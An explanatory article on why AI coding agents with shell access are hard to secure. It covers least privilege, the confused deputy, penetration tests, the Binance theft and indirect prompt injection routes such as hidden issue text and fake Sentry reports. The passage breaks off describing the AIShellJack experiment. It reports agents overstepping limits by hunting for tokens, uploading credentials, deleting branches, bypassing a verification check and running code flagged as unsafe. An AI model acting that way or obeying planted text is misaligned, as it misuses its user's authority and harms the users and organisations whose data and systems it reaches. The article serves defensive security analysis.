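# Why AI coding agents with shell access are hard to secure

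## What a coding agent with a shell can do and reach

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read code, edit it and run programs until it has finished a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known; Cursor and GitHub Copilot build the same kind of agent into a code editor. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the project's tests and reports back. Earlier assistants proposed lines of code for a person to accept or reject, whereas an agent acts directly on the machine, often the developer's own laptop. Much of the difficulty in securing an agent comes from its most useful tool, the shell, which is the operating system's command interpreter and can start any installed program.

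A developer might clone a repository (copy a project and its history from a hosting site such as GitHub) and ask an agent to fix a failing test in it. In this example, the developer's laptop holds a cloud key, which gives access to the company's storage and servers, and a Git token, which lets programs push code to the developer's repositories. An attacker wrote one of the files in the cloned repository, but the developer doesn't know this and the project builds normally. The agent has to read the code, edit a few lines and run the test. It doesn't need the key or the token, but its commands run on the laptop that holds both.

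### The agent loop

The model takes in text and produces text. It usually runs on the vendor's servers, and it cannot open a file or start a program. The harness does that for it. The harness is ordinary software, running on the laptop in this case, that passes text to the model, runs the tool calls the model returns, and applies permission rules.

The harness first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model receives. This includes standing instructions from the vendor, a description of each available tool, any instruction file in the project and the developer's request. The model returns either an answer for the developer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. For the failing test, the first call might name the shell tool and give the command that starts the test suite. The harness checks the call against its permission rules and, if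 they allow it, runs the command. It then appends the command's output to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. Later calls might open the file named in the error message, edit it and run the test again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call.

The model can act only through the harness, so the harness is an obvious place for a check. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so an instruction in a prompt or project file can affect what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. It is harder to control the text that comes back to the model. Whatever a command prints enters the same context as the developer's request, no matter who wrote it. Once the agent opens the attacker's file, the file's contents are in context alongside the request to fix the test, and they too can act as instructions.

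### Why developers want the agent to have a shell

Developers use commands for much of their work, including compiling code, running tests, installing the packages a project depends on, and recording and publishing changes with the version control program Git. An agent without a shell could edit a faulty line of code, but it could not run the tests to check the fix. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, treats shell access as essential to a coding agent. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, describe an editor's agent that responds to a short request for a web app by planning the work, installing dependencies, writing and testing the code, and possibly even deploying it. Bolin (2026), in *Codex サンドボックスの内部*, lists running commands on the user's computer among Codex's most frequent operations and adds that it carries risk.

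A shell is a different kind of tool from one with a fixed function. A file-reading tool takes a path and returns the contents of one file, so the people who build the harness know in advance everything it can do and can write a rule, such as "only inside this project", that covers every call. A shell tool takes a string that is itself a small program. It can join several commands together, pass the output of one to another, or start an interpreter such as Python, which then runs a further program of any length. The effects of a shell call therefore depend very little on the tool's description and mostly on what else is on the machine and what the user's account is allowed to do.

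Agents can also pick the shell when a narrower tool would do, even with no attacker involved. Goel built a minimal agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools: one to read files, one to write them, a shell, one for web requests and one to trigger an automated pipeline. On a task that needed only file reading and writing, the agent went beyond the task's scope in four of ten runs, typically by using the shell. The test used a single 2025 model and no permission checks, so the result is weak evidence of how often current products do this.

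### What the agent's commands can reach

When the harness starts a command, the operating system treats it like any other program the developer runs. The process runs under the developer's account, and that account's permissions determine which files the process may open, whether a person typed the command or a model generated it. The agent therefore has all of its user's permissions unless something else restricts it.

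On a typical laptop, a coding agent with a shell can reach the source code of every project on the disk, including projects unrelated to the task. It can also reach environment variables, which are named values that a process inherits from the program that started it. Developers often put passwords and service keys in these variables to keep them out of the code. The home folder usually contains SSH keys, which log the developer in to remote servers, and the files where cloud tools and Git store their tokens. It also contains browser profiles, with browsing history and the cookies of signed-in sites, and the shell's own history, which sometimes includes old passwords. If the laptop is on a company network, the agent can often connect to internal services that outsiders cannot reach.

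Some of this material has further protection. A passphrase may protect an SSH key, browsers encrypt part of what they store, and a process under an ordinary account does not have administrator rights. But the agent's potential reach is realistic enough that vendors plan for it. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, lists SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser profiles and shell history as material the agent should not put in a commit or a public paste unless the user has named both the source and the destination. The same default rules let the agent read a project's .env file, a common place for secrets, and send a credential to the service it belongs to. Banning all contact with credentials would stop a good deal of normal work, because programs under development need them to run.

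The Git token lets the agent affect machines beyond the laptop. In many repositories, pushing a change starts a pipeline, an automated sequence of builds, tests and deployments. The machines that run the pipeline may hold production credentials and deployment rights that the developer's laptop lacks. Goel describes such pipelines as a form of privilege amplification, because an agent in a tightly restricted container can still write a script and trigger a workflow that runs it with greater privileges.

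Goel's experiment also tested how readily an agent comes into contact with secrets in its environment. In the scenario where credentials were stored in environment variables, all ten unprotected runs ended in unsafe behaviour, which Goel defines as any action beyond the task's intended scope, including access to secrets. The scenarios were designed to bring out this risk, so the rate should not be assumed to hold in everyday use. Still, every command inherits the environment and can read any secrets in it without a special step.

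What a coding agent can reach depends as much on the contents of the machine as on the agent itself. When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, it works in an isolated container and cannot access the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, secrets the user has configured are available in that container only during setup, and the system removes them before the agent starts.

### Permission modes and current defaults

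Products differ in what must happen before a tool call runs, and most offer several arrangements that users can often combine. The oldest is a permission prompt, where the harness stops before each action and the user approves or refuses it. Allow rules reduce the number of prompts by letting any command that matches a stored pattern run without one. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to restrict the files and network that a process can reach, so commands can run freely within those limits. An approval classifier is a language model that decides in the user's place whether an action may run. The last arrangement has no checks, so the harness runs nearly everything the model returns.

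Claude Code used to start in what is now called Manual mode, which prompts the user before most edits, shell commands and network requests. On August 14, 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans began to start in auto mode, which uses an approval classifier, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By late November, auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, except for organisations that use the configuration for US health-privacy law. In recent versions, unattended runs start in Manual mode, and the harness refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for a rule or a program to grant it.

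In auto mode, the agent can read files, edit most files inside the project, and run commands that match a narrow allow rule without going through the classifier. In an interactive session, the first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the project, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow such reads. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier. Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, which works independently of the permission mode.

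By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where the agent can edit files and run routine commands in the current workspace, without network access. The agent asks the user before going beyond those limits. This was still the default in September 2026, when OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, listed the user as the default reviewer. Users can turn on Auto-review, which sends those requests to a second agent but leaves the sandbox unchanged, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. They can also choose full access, which removes both the sandbox and the approvals.

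Codex's default sandbox lets commands read anywhere on the disk but write only in the workspace and the temporary folder, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). In the example, a command could therefore open the file with the cloud key but could not send it over the network without approval. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so its classifier would be the main control on a shell command's access to both the key and the network.

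Defaults describe only part of actual use, because many developers change them. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, where Claude Code still stops only a few actions, such as a command to delete the whole home folder. These figures predate the change of default, when Claude Code still asked for permission by default.

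### Four causes of a harmful action

Different causes of a destructive command call for different precautions. The threat model in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and works towards it, but takes a step the user would not have approved. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Such behaviour is hard to detect because each step resembles competent problem-solving. If the failing test needed a file from cloud storage, the agent on the laptop might likewise find the cloud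 key and use it.

An agent can also cause damage on a large scale. In a later incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of graphics processors during training jobs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic has published examples without saying how many sessions they came from, so they show that such incidents happen but not how often.

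In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It may mistake a shared database for a test copy, or a colleague's branch for its own. When one user told an agent to "cancel my job", the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. In practice, mistakes are hard to tell apart from overeagerness. Anthropic attributes the deletion of remote branches after a misread instruction to overeagerness, but one could as easily call it a misunderstanding. Mistakes and overeagerness can both cause harm without an attacker, so a developer who works only with trusted code still faces both.

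Prompt injection requires an attacker, who plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output to redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. In the example, the danger comes from the one file the attacker wrote. The attacker doesn't need access to the laptop because the agent already has it.

A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic published the threat model, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates each model for it before release. Goel assumes that agents are benign but fallible. This assumption affects the choice of controls, because a misaligned model may ignore a prompt instruction to stay within the task, while the operating system enforces file permissions regardless of the model's goals.

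## The agent acts with all of its user's authority

File permissions apply to every process on the laptop, whatever goal a model is pursuing, but they are set for the developer's account, which can do far more than fix a failing test. Security researchers call this ambient authority, which a program has because of the account it runs under, without anyone having granted it for a particular purpose. When a command opens a file, the operating system checks the account's permissions and doesn't check what the command is for.

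A user can also grant authority as part of a specific request. When someone uploads a photo to a website, the browser opens a file dialog, the person picks a picture, and the site receives only that picture. By choosing the file, the person gives the site permission to read it. A coding agent's shell commands, by contrast, start with access to nearly everything the developer has, and asking the agent to fix a test doesn't reduce it.

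An agent that acts with all of its user's authority breaks the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on the design of shared computers, states that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents, since a program that can write to only a few files can damage only those files when it goes wrong. They added that if fewer programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine when it is misused.

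Goel expresses the same idea formally by defining an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the environment where the tools run and P the authority available there. Risk arises when P exceeds what the task requires and tool calls carry the excess authority, especially if untrusted input has influenced those calls. Fixing the failing test requires only reading and writing in one project and running the programs that the test uses, so the cloud key and the Git token are excess authority.

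It is easy to identify the access a task needs in an example, but much harder to do so in advance. The developer's request is one line long and names no files. The agent finds out which files matter by reading the error message, and it may discover halfway through that it needs to download a package. A rule written before the task starts will probably allow too much or too little. Giving the agent the full access of the developer's account is a convenient default because that access is always sufficient.

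### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the best-known account of what goes wrong when a program has more authority than it needs. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output.

The company later changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file in the directory SYSX. Customers had no right to write in that directory, so the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file there. SYSX also contained the company's billing records. A customer ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which opened the file for writing because the compiler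 had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Nobody had stolen a password or tampered with the compiler, and the operating system had applied its rules correctly. The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, because it held authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that had licensed it. It should have used only the customer's authority to open the debugging file. But its request contained just the file's name, and the system allowed anything that either authority would have allowed. A confused deputy is a program led in this way to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

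Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have given it one for the billing file because no customer had one.

In the running example, the attacker can't access the developer's cloud storage, but the agent can. If something in the attacker's file leads the agent to use the cloud key, the attacker benefits from the developer's authority. This closely resembles the Tymshare case, with two differences. The compiler needed its licence to store the statistics, while the agent doesn't need the key to fix the test, so the developer could remove the key without affecting this task. On the other hand, Hardy's customer named a particular output file, which the system could have turned into a capability, while the developer asked for a fix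 without naming any resource.

The term "confused deputy" matters in practice because other kinds of compromise call for different responses. A scanner may find and remove malware, which is the attacker's own program, but the developer chose to install the agent. An attacker who steals a password or token can use it from anywhere until someone revokes it. A confused deputy can do damage without the credential being stolen, and replacing the credential doesn't prevent the same misuse. Employers use background checks and the threat of prosecution against malicious insiders, who intend to abuse their legitimate access, but neither measure addresses an agent that has no such intent.

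These categories can follow one another in a single attack. An agent acting as a confused deputy might install malware that steals a token, after which the attacker no longer needs the agent.

### What desktop security models assume

The developer's laptop already has several layers of protection, which stay active while the agent runs. Each was designed for a particular threat and is based on an assumption about where harm comes from.

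Per-user file permissions date from when many people shared a computer. They stop one user from reading or changing another's files, but they assume that a program does what the person who started it wants. That was reasonable when the likely intruder was another user of the same machine. The attacker who wrote a file in the cloned repository has no account on the laptop. Every process in the example runs as the developer, as do the programs that legitimately use the key, so file permissions give them all the same access to it.

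Administrator prompts, such as User Account Control on Windows or the sudo command on Linux and macOS, require explicit approval before a program changes system files or installs a driver, on the assumption that serious damage needs administrator rights. But the most valuable things on a developer's laptop are usually the source code, keys and tokens, which an ordinary process can read. A command can open the file with the cloud key or push to a repository without triggering an administrator prompt.

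In code signing, a publisher signs a program with a private key so that the operating system can verify that the program came from that publisher and that nobody has altered it since. Users treat this as evidence of how the program will behave, because a known company has a reputation to lose and the same file should do the same things on every machine. An agent's harness, the shell and Git can all have valid signatures, but no signature covers the text that determines which commands they run or in what order. The model is usually not part of the signed file either.

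Malware scanners look for files that match known malicious ones, and newer products also watch for suspicious behaviour. Both methods depend on malicious activity looking different from legitimate activity, but a coding agent uses the same programs as the developer, for much the same purposes. Development tools read configuration files, open network connections and upload data every day, so a scanner that blocked these actions would make the laptop useless for the developer's work. A scanner may still catch an agent that downloads a known virus, but it has little evidence to act on if the agent uses Git to push the project's files to the wrong repository.

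Phone operating systems are stricter, and desktop systems have adopted parts of their approach. Each application gets its own storage and needs permission to use the camera, the contacts or another application's files. This works well for an application with a narrow purpose, such as a photo editor, because its developers can list what it needs in advance. A coding agent is meant to work across other people's tools and files, so its list would have to include most of what the developer uses. On macOS, commands started from a terminal generally inherit the terminal application's permissions, so a developer who has given the terminal access to the whole disk has also given that access to the agent's commands. A sandbox could cover a single task instead of an application, but someone would have to set its limits.

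The browser is the closest comparison to the agent, since it constantly runs code written by strangers. Its main defence is the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one site from reading another site's data. The browser can enforce this because every script comes from an identifiable address and has to go through the browser to reach anything else. Text in an agent's context may be labelled with its source, but ordinary harnesses don't enforce any boundary based on that label. The model processes the developer's request and the attacker's file together, and the resulting command runs with the developer's full authority.

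Most of these protections allow or block an action based on which user or program is performing it. They can ignore the reason for the action as long as the program's identity gives a fair idea of what it will do. That assumption fails when a legitimate, signed program chooses its actions at run time based on text it has just read. The protections still keep other users out and make it harder to replace the harness with a fake, but they don't stop a command that misuses the cloud key, because it comes from the right user and the right program.

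### Whether an ordinary script is any safer

Developers have always run programs with this much authority. A build script, an installer or a test suite can read the cloud key and use the Git token as easily as an agent can. If a test runs code from the attacker's file, the attacker gets access to the developer's whole account, whether or not an agent is involved. On this view, an agent is just another program, and the complaint is about desktop computers in general.

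A script's behaviour is fixed before it reads hostile input. An oddly named file might make a backup script fail, but no file should make it upload the disk to a stranger. Someone can read the script, test it on harmless data and expect the same behaviour tomorrow. An agent's model writes each new command after reading the output of the last one, so nobody can review the commands before the agent starts.

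A fixed program can still be unsafe to run with more authority than it needs, because its input can determine what it does. A Python interpreter is a fixed program that does whatever its input specifies. For years, word processors ran macros hidden in documents, and programming errors regularly let data take control of software that was never meant to execute it. Hardy's compiler was also a fixed program, and a single file name was enough to make it misuse its authority.

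When a fixed program treats data as instructions, its developers can repair the fault if it was accidental, or switch the feature off if it was deliberate, as with macros. A coding agent's purpose is to act on text, so nobody can switch that off and still have an agent. The difference is clearest with files that contain no code. A developer can open a README file (the text that introduces a project) in an editor without much risk, even if an attacker wrote it, but if an agent reads the same file, the contents may influence the next command it runs.

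The objection is right that the amount of authority is the same in both cases, and it holds for any attack in which the developer runs the attacker's code. But an agent increases the number of things that can direct that authority, so an attacker who previously had to get code executed may now only need to get the agent to read a paragraph. The agent is also less predictable when nobody is attacking it. A script that behaved well in testing will normally do the same thing again, while Goel's agent strayed outside the same simple task in some runs and not in others.

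### Surplus authority in tests of real and experimental agents

Goel also tested the effect of reducing the agent's authority. In the scenario where all ten unprotected runs exposed secrets held in environment variables, Goel removed those secrets from the environment and ran the test ten more times. None of the new runs leaked anything, and all ten completed the task. In the scenario that needed only file access, removing the unneeded tools reduced out-of-scope behaviour from four runs in ten to none, although completed tasks fell from seven to six. By contrast, filtering hostile instructions out of the agent's input still left half the runs unsafe.

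The perfect scores partly reflect the design of the tests. Goel chose tasks that did not need the secrets, so removing the secrets was bound to cause little disruption. Goel leaves open whether the results carry over to production systems, where legitimate work often requires broader authority. The experiment does support the modest claim that removing a credential works better than hoping the model won't touch it, if the person setting up the agent knows the credential is unnecessary.

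Goel also describes, but does not test, a scenario closer to Hardy's compiler. A company runs one agent for all its developers and gives it a credential that can read every internal repository. An employee can then get a file from a repository they are not allowed to read, without breaking into anything, by asking the agent to retrieve it with the company's credential. Goel proposes having the agent act with a token limited to what the person asking may see, which is the same idea as Hardy's separation of authorities.

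Evidence from commercial products comes from penetration tests, in which a company authorises specialists to try to break into its systems. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agent products. The team had expected that stricter coding standards and formal reviews might leave such products with fewer or subtler flaws than open-source agents, but it found the same familiar kinds of weaknesses.

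The first product was an assistant that fixed bugs reported on GitHub. Anyone who could view a repository could open an issue describing a bug, but the assistant started only when the repository's owner added a special tag. It then read the issue, examined a copy of the code and proposed a fix. The testers showed that an issue could contain instructions invisible on the rendered page but present in the raw text the assistant received. An owner could therefore read the issue carefully, see nothing wrong and add the tag.

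The assistant's terminal tool was restricted to approved commands, but some approved programs can start others, and the testers used this to run commands of their own choosing on the machine that hosted the assistant. The container there was poorly isolated, so they could reach internal resources from inside it, including cloud storage with copies of other subscribers' repositories. Someone who was only allowed to open an issue on one project could therefore have reached the code of several projects.

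When the testers asked the development team about safeguards, the team replied that an owner who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues object that people cannot consent to instructions they cannot see. The owner of one repository also has no right to approve access to anyone else's, so even a fully informed owner could not have authorised what the assistant was able to do. The assistant got its authority from the platform that hosted it, and the owner's permission did not limit that authority.

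The second product was a platform where customers designed their own agents, with tools that included a Python interpreter. Running code was an intended feature, so the testers focused on what that code could reach. They found no restrictions on outgoing connections and little filtering of requests to the operating system, and the container could still access sensitive resources on its host. The environment contained certificates and the addresses of internal services. Data from earlier sessions also persisted, so one customer might find files left by another.

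The model on that platform identified some of the testers' code as potentially unsafe but generated and ran it anyway. A more cautious model would have prevented this, but users could still have run custom tools through a debugging page that didn't involve the model.

According to Eykholt and colleagues, the development team relied on cloud infrastructure that had hosted ordinary applications without trouble. Those applications offered a fixed set of functions, so the account they ran under could have more authority than it needed for years without anyone finding a way to use it. An agent that writes and runs code in response to outside text gives people a way to use that authority. The researchers call the result a "controllable insider threat", which describes the agent's position well as long as any malice is understood to come from someone other than the agent.

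Two tests are too few to establish how common such arrangements are. The testers had access to the first product's source code, which sped up their work, though they judge that a determined attacker could have learned much the same from outside. Both tests predate the current generation of models. Newer models may differ in how easily they follow a planted instruction, but the choice of model has much less effect on what a command can reach once it is running in a badly isolated container.

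### Damage without an attacker

Saltzer and Schroeder's concern with accidents also applies to agents. Anthropic's internal incident log includes deleted branches, an uploaded GitHub token, and attempts to run migrations against a production database. A migration changes a database's structure, for example by adding or removing a column, and a faulty one can destroy live data. No outsider took part in any of these incidents. The model tried these actions because it was overeager, but each attempt also required an account or token with permission to perform it.

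In the branch incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. If the agent's Git credential had allowed it to add commits but not delete branches, the command would have failed with an error. Likewise, an agent developing a database migration can try it on a test copy and doesn't need a password for the live system.

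Another case in the log shows how excess authority can let an agent bypass a safeguard. A deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips verification. Such options exist because experienced engineers sometimes have good reason to override a faulty check. The agent's account let it override checks as the engineer could, but the agent didn't know when that was appropriate.

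Least privilege cannot prevent every accident of this kind. If the user did want old branches removed from the server, the agent needed permission to delete some of them, and a credential that allows this will usually also allow it to delete a branch that a colleague plans to finish next week. Similarly, the agent that tried to cancel the wrong job presumably needed permission to cancel jobs. In such cases a narrower credential limits how much a mistake can destroy, but somebody still has to decide whether the particular action is what the user intended.

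A wrongly deleted branch can often be restored from a colleague's copy, but uploading the token to a shared cluster creates a risk that continues after the upload. Other people or programs may be able to use the token until someone revokes it. If it can write to every repository the engineer works on, all of them are at risk.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, a large exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance reported that an internal AI tool had played a part. How far the tool's authority explains the loss depends on what the tool did, and there is little public information about that.

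*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) recounts how the attack began in June. An engineer on the team that developed Binance's wallets wanted to install a popular AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. The harm in this step came from an ordinary fake installer, and the coding tool was only the reason for the download, although the full headline attributes the theft to "vibe coding", meaning programming by describing to an AI what one wants. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

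In September the attackers approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and, after some interviews, sent a programming assignment. The code ran during setup and replaced a real development tool with a version that took commands from them. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, adds that Binance's security software did not detect it. This step best supports the objection that agents add nothing new, because an engineer ran a stranger's code on a work computer and the stranger gained the engineer's authority without needing a model.

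On October 20, the attackers used an internal AI tool to help them take over two wallet developers' systems from the infected computer, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Greig also reports that they started from the compromised device, and quotes Binance, which listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that during this step the attackers found a token with permission to deploy containers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to deploy a container with a malicious script, which reached the internal service that signs transactions. The first transfers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes.

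Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, traced it to an engineer's compromised laptop and access to a service container. It reported no evidence that any private wallet key had leaked. The attackers apparently didn't need the keys, because the signing service had the authority to sign and accepted their requests. This resembles Hardy's compiler, but the attackers used valid stolen credentials, so it is simpler to describe the attack as a stolen account.

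The attackers could have used the AI tool in several ways. It may have run under the second engineer's account, and the attackers, who already controlled that computer, may have used it like any other program there. The tool would then have added convenience but no new authority. It may instead have had its own credentials for other engineers' machines and carried out requests that the second engineer could not have made directly, which would make it a confused deputy in the full sense. The attackers may also have used it to place instructions where other people's agents would read them. Greig, Constantin and Radar Digital all covered Binance's account of the theft, but none of them describes what the tool was, what it could reach or whether it had a shell. Without those facts, nobody outside the investigation can tell which explanation is right.

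Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the poisoned installer, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an "over-broad deployment permission", and says that "None of it required a model". The published sequence of events supports his view. The attackers used malware and stolen credentials to get in, stay in and take the money. The AI tool accounts for at most part of their move from one computer to two others, a kind of move that intruders have long made without AI.

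Binance has since rebuilt the tool and hired outside experts to review the company's preliminary findings, according to Radar Digital. The findings may still show that the tool had more authority than the engineer who used it. There is less doubt about the deployment token. It let anyone who held it start new software that could reach the service that signs withdrawals, and an attacker who had started with one engineer's laptop could get to it.

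## Text the agent reads can act as an instruction

Prompt injection happens when a model takes text from someone with no say over the task and treats it as an instruction. It requires only text that the agent will read, whereas the Binance attackers needed engineers to install or run their software.

The attacker's file in the cloned repository might contain a comment with an instruction to send a configuration file to an outside address. The injection succeeds if the agent runs a command that sends the file, and fails if the agent reads the comment but only fixes the test. The comment is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from its text alone whether the injection will succeed.

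### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

People use "prompt injection" in a narrower and a wider sense. In OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, the attacker is always a third party, neither the user nor the AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers direct injection, where the user tries to override instructions from the company that built the product, for example to get a discount from a shop's chatbot. In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the system will process later, without ever talking to the system.

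A developer on their own laptop has little to gain from direct injection, because they can already do everything the agent can. Indirect injection lets someone else use the agent's authority, which makes the agent a confused deputy. In discussions of coding agents, "prompt injection" usually means the indirect form.

Indirect injection differs from jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal training and obtain an answer that the vendor's policy forbids, such as help with a weapon. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the action may be one that no policy forbids. For example, a developer may ask an agent to push code to a repository as part of normal work, but an attacker may use the same action to steal the code. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection against indirect injection, because the model has to identify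 who requested the action.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition to attack 13 models, for which they chose harmful actions close to the agent's assigned work. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might find planted instructions to add a backdoor, which is a hidden way into the program.

### One sequence of tokens

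Before a model processes its context, software converts the text into tokens, which are numbered units often about the size of a short word. Let *s* be the vendor's standing instructions, *u* the developer's request and *d* the contents of a file. The model receives all three as one sequence and generates its reply *y* a token at a time, with probability

P(y | s, u, d) = P(y₁ | s, u, d) × P(y₂ | s, u, d, y₁) × …

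The same learned weights process every part of the sequence. The tokens in *d* have to affect the reply, or the agent couldn't fix the code it had just read. Nothing in the calculation gives *s* and *u* authority that *d* lacks.

The harness or the vendor's servers put a special marker before each message to show whether it comes from the system, the user or a tool, and they can stop a file's contents from producing a genuine marker. But a marker is another token, and its effect on the model comes from training. The model was trained on many examples in which the right reply followed the user's message and ignored commands in a tool's output, so it tends to do the same with new text. A permission rule in the harness is ordinary code that applies the same test every time, whereas the model's tendency can weaken when the text is unusual or persuasive. Participants in the competition had some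 success against both GPT and Claude models with text that imitated the markers.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection, a much older attack on databases, looks like the same problem. Programs use the SQL language to query databases. A careless website might build a query by pasting a visitor's name into an SQL command. If the visitor types SQL into the form instead of a name, the database may run it, and the visitor can then read or change everything the database holds.

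The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database parses the command before filling the blank with the visitor's text, which the program supplies separately. Because the command's structure is already fixed, the database treats the text as a value even if it is valid SQL, so nobody has to recognise hostile input.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance between the two attacks misleads many security professionals. The article uses the example of a recruitment tool that asks a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. A database can store that CV without executing any of it, but a model has to process the words to score them,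 and inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model has no equivalent of the blank for data in a parameterised query, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that safer defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. He warns of a similar wave of attacks as companies add language models to most of their applications, this time with no complete fix.

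Coding agents often need to follow directions in the text they read, whereas a website never needs to treat a visitor's name as a command. A README may give the command that starts the tests, and an error message may name a package that the developer has to install. Developers expect the agent to act on both. Even a model with separate inputs for instructions and data would therefore have to let some of the data guide its actions, and judge which directions the developer would want it to follow.

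### Where strangers' text enters development work

Developers may think of their project as a private workspace, but much of the text an agent reads there comes from elsewhere.

| Source of text | Who can write it | How it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files, including comments and READMEs | The project's owner and anyone whose changes the owner accepts | The agent searches the project and opens files |
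| Issues and pull requests (bug reports and proposed changes) | On many public projects, anyone with an account | The developer asks for a bug fix or a review |
| Documentation and other web pages | The site's owner, and often people who post comments | The agent looks up a library or an error message |
| Error reports and logs | Anyone who can make the application record an error | The agent investigates a fault |
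| Package descriptions | Whoever published the package | The agent chooses or installs a package |
| Shared rule files, which describe how to work on a project | Whoever wrote or last edited them | The harness adds them to the context |
| Output from connected tools, such as email or chat | Anyone who can send a message or edit a record | The agent queries the service |

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes other, less obvious routes of attack. A flaw in the Windsurf editor allowed instructions in a file's name to enter the prompt without the agent opening the file. An agent asked only to summarise a public chat channel may encounter instructions in a single unread message. The harness also executes some project files directly, which is dangerous because the model has no chance to reject them.

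Reading the text first doesn't always protect the developer. The GitHub issue that the IBM testers planted, for instance, contained instructions that didn't appear on the rendered page.

A reputable service can also pass on a stranger's text. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a case involving Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. Many reports come from website visitors' browsers, so Sentry has to accept reports from the public, and a stranger can submit a false one. Researchers at Tenet Security submitted reports containing text that looked like Sentry's advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the false report through a connected tool and ran the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

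Tenet reported that this worked in most of its tests, on products that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet sells security for AI agents, and Muncaster's article doesn't break the results down by model or permission setting, so they are better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it does. Agentjacking is indirect prompt injection through a channel that developers had little reason to suspect, although Tenet called it a new class of attack. The developer's request, the Sentry account and the connection to it were all genuine, and Tenet says security software therefore had nothing malicious to detect.

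### The AIShellJack experiment

In 2025, Liu and colleagues measured how often planted text led a coding product to run commands. Their test system, AIShellJack, used 314 planted instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. Each instruction called for an action, such as listing environment variables or creating a user account. Most described the action in neutral language, and the agent had to work out the command.

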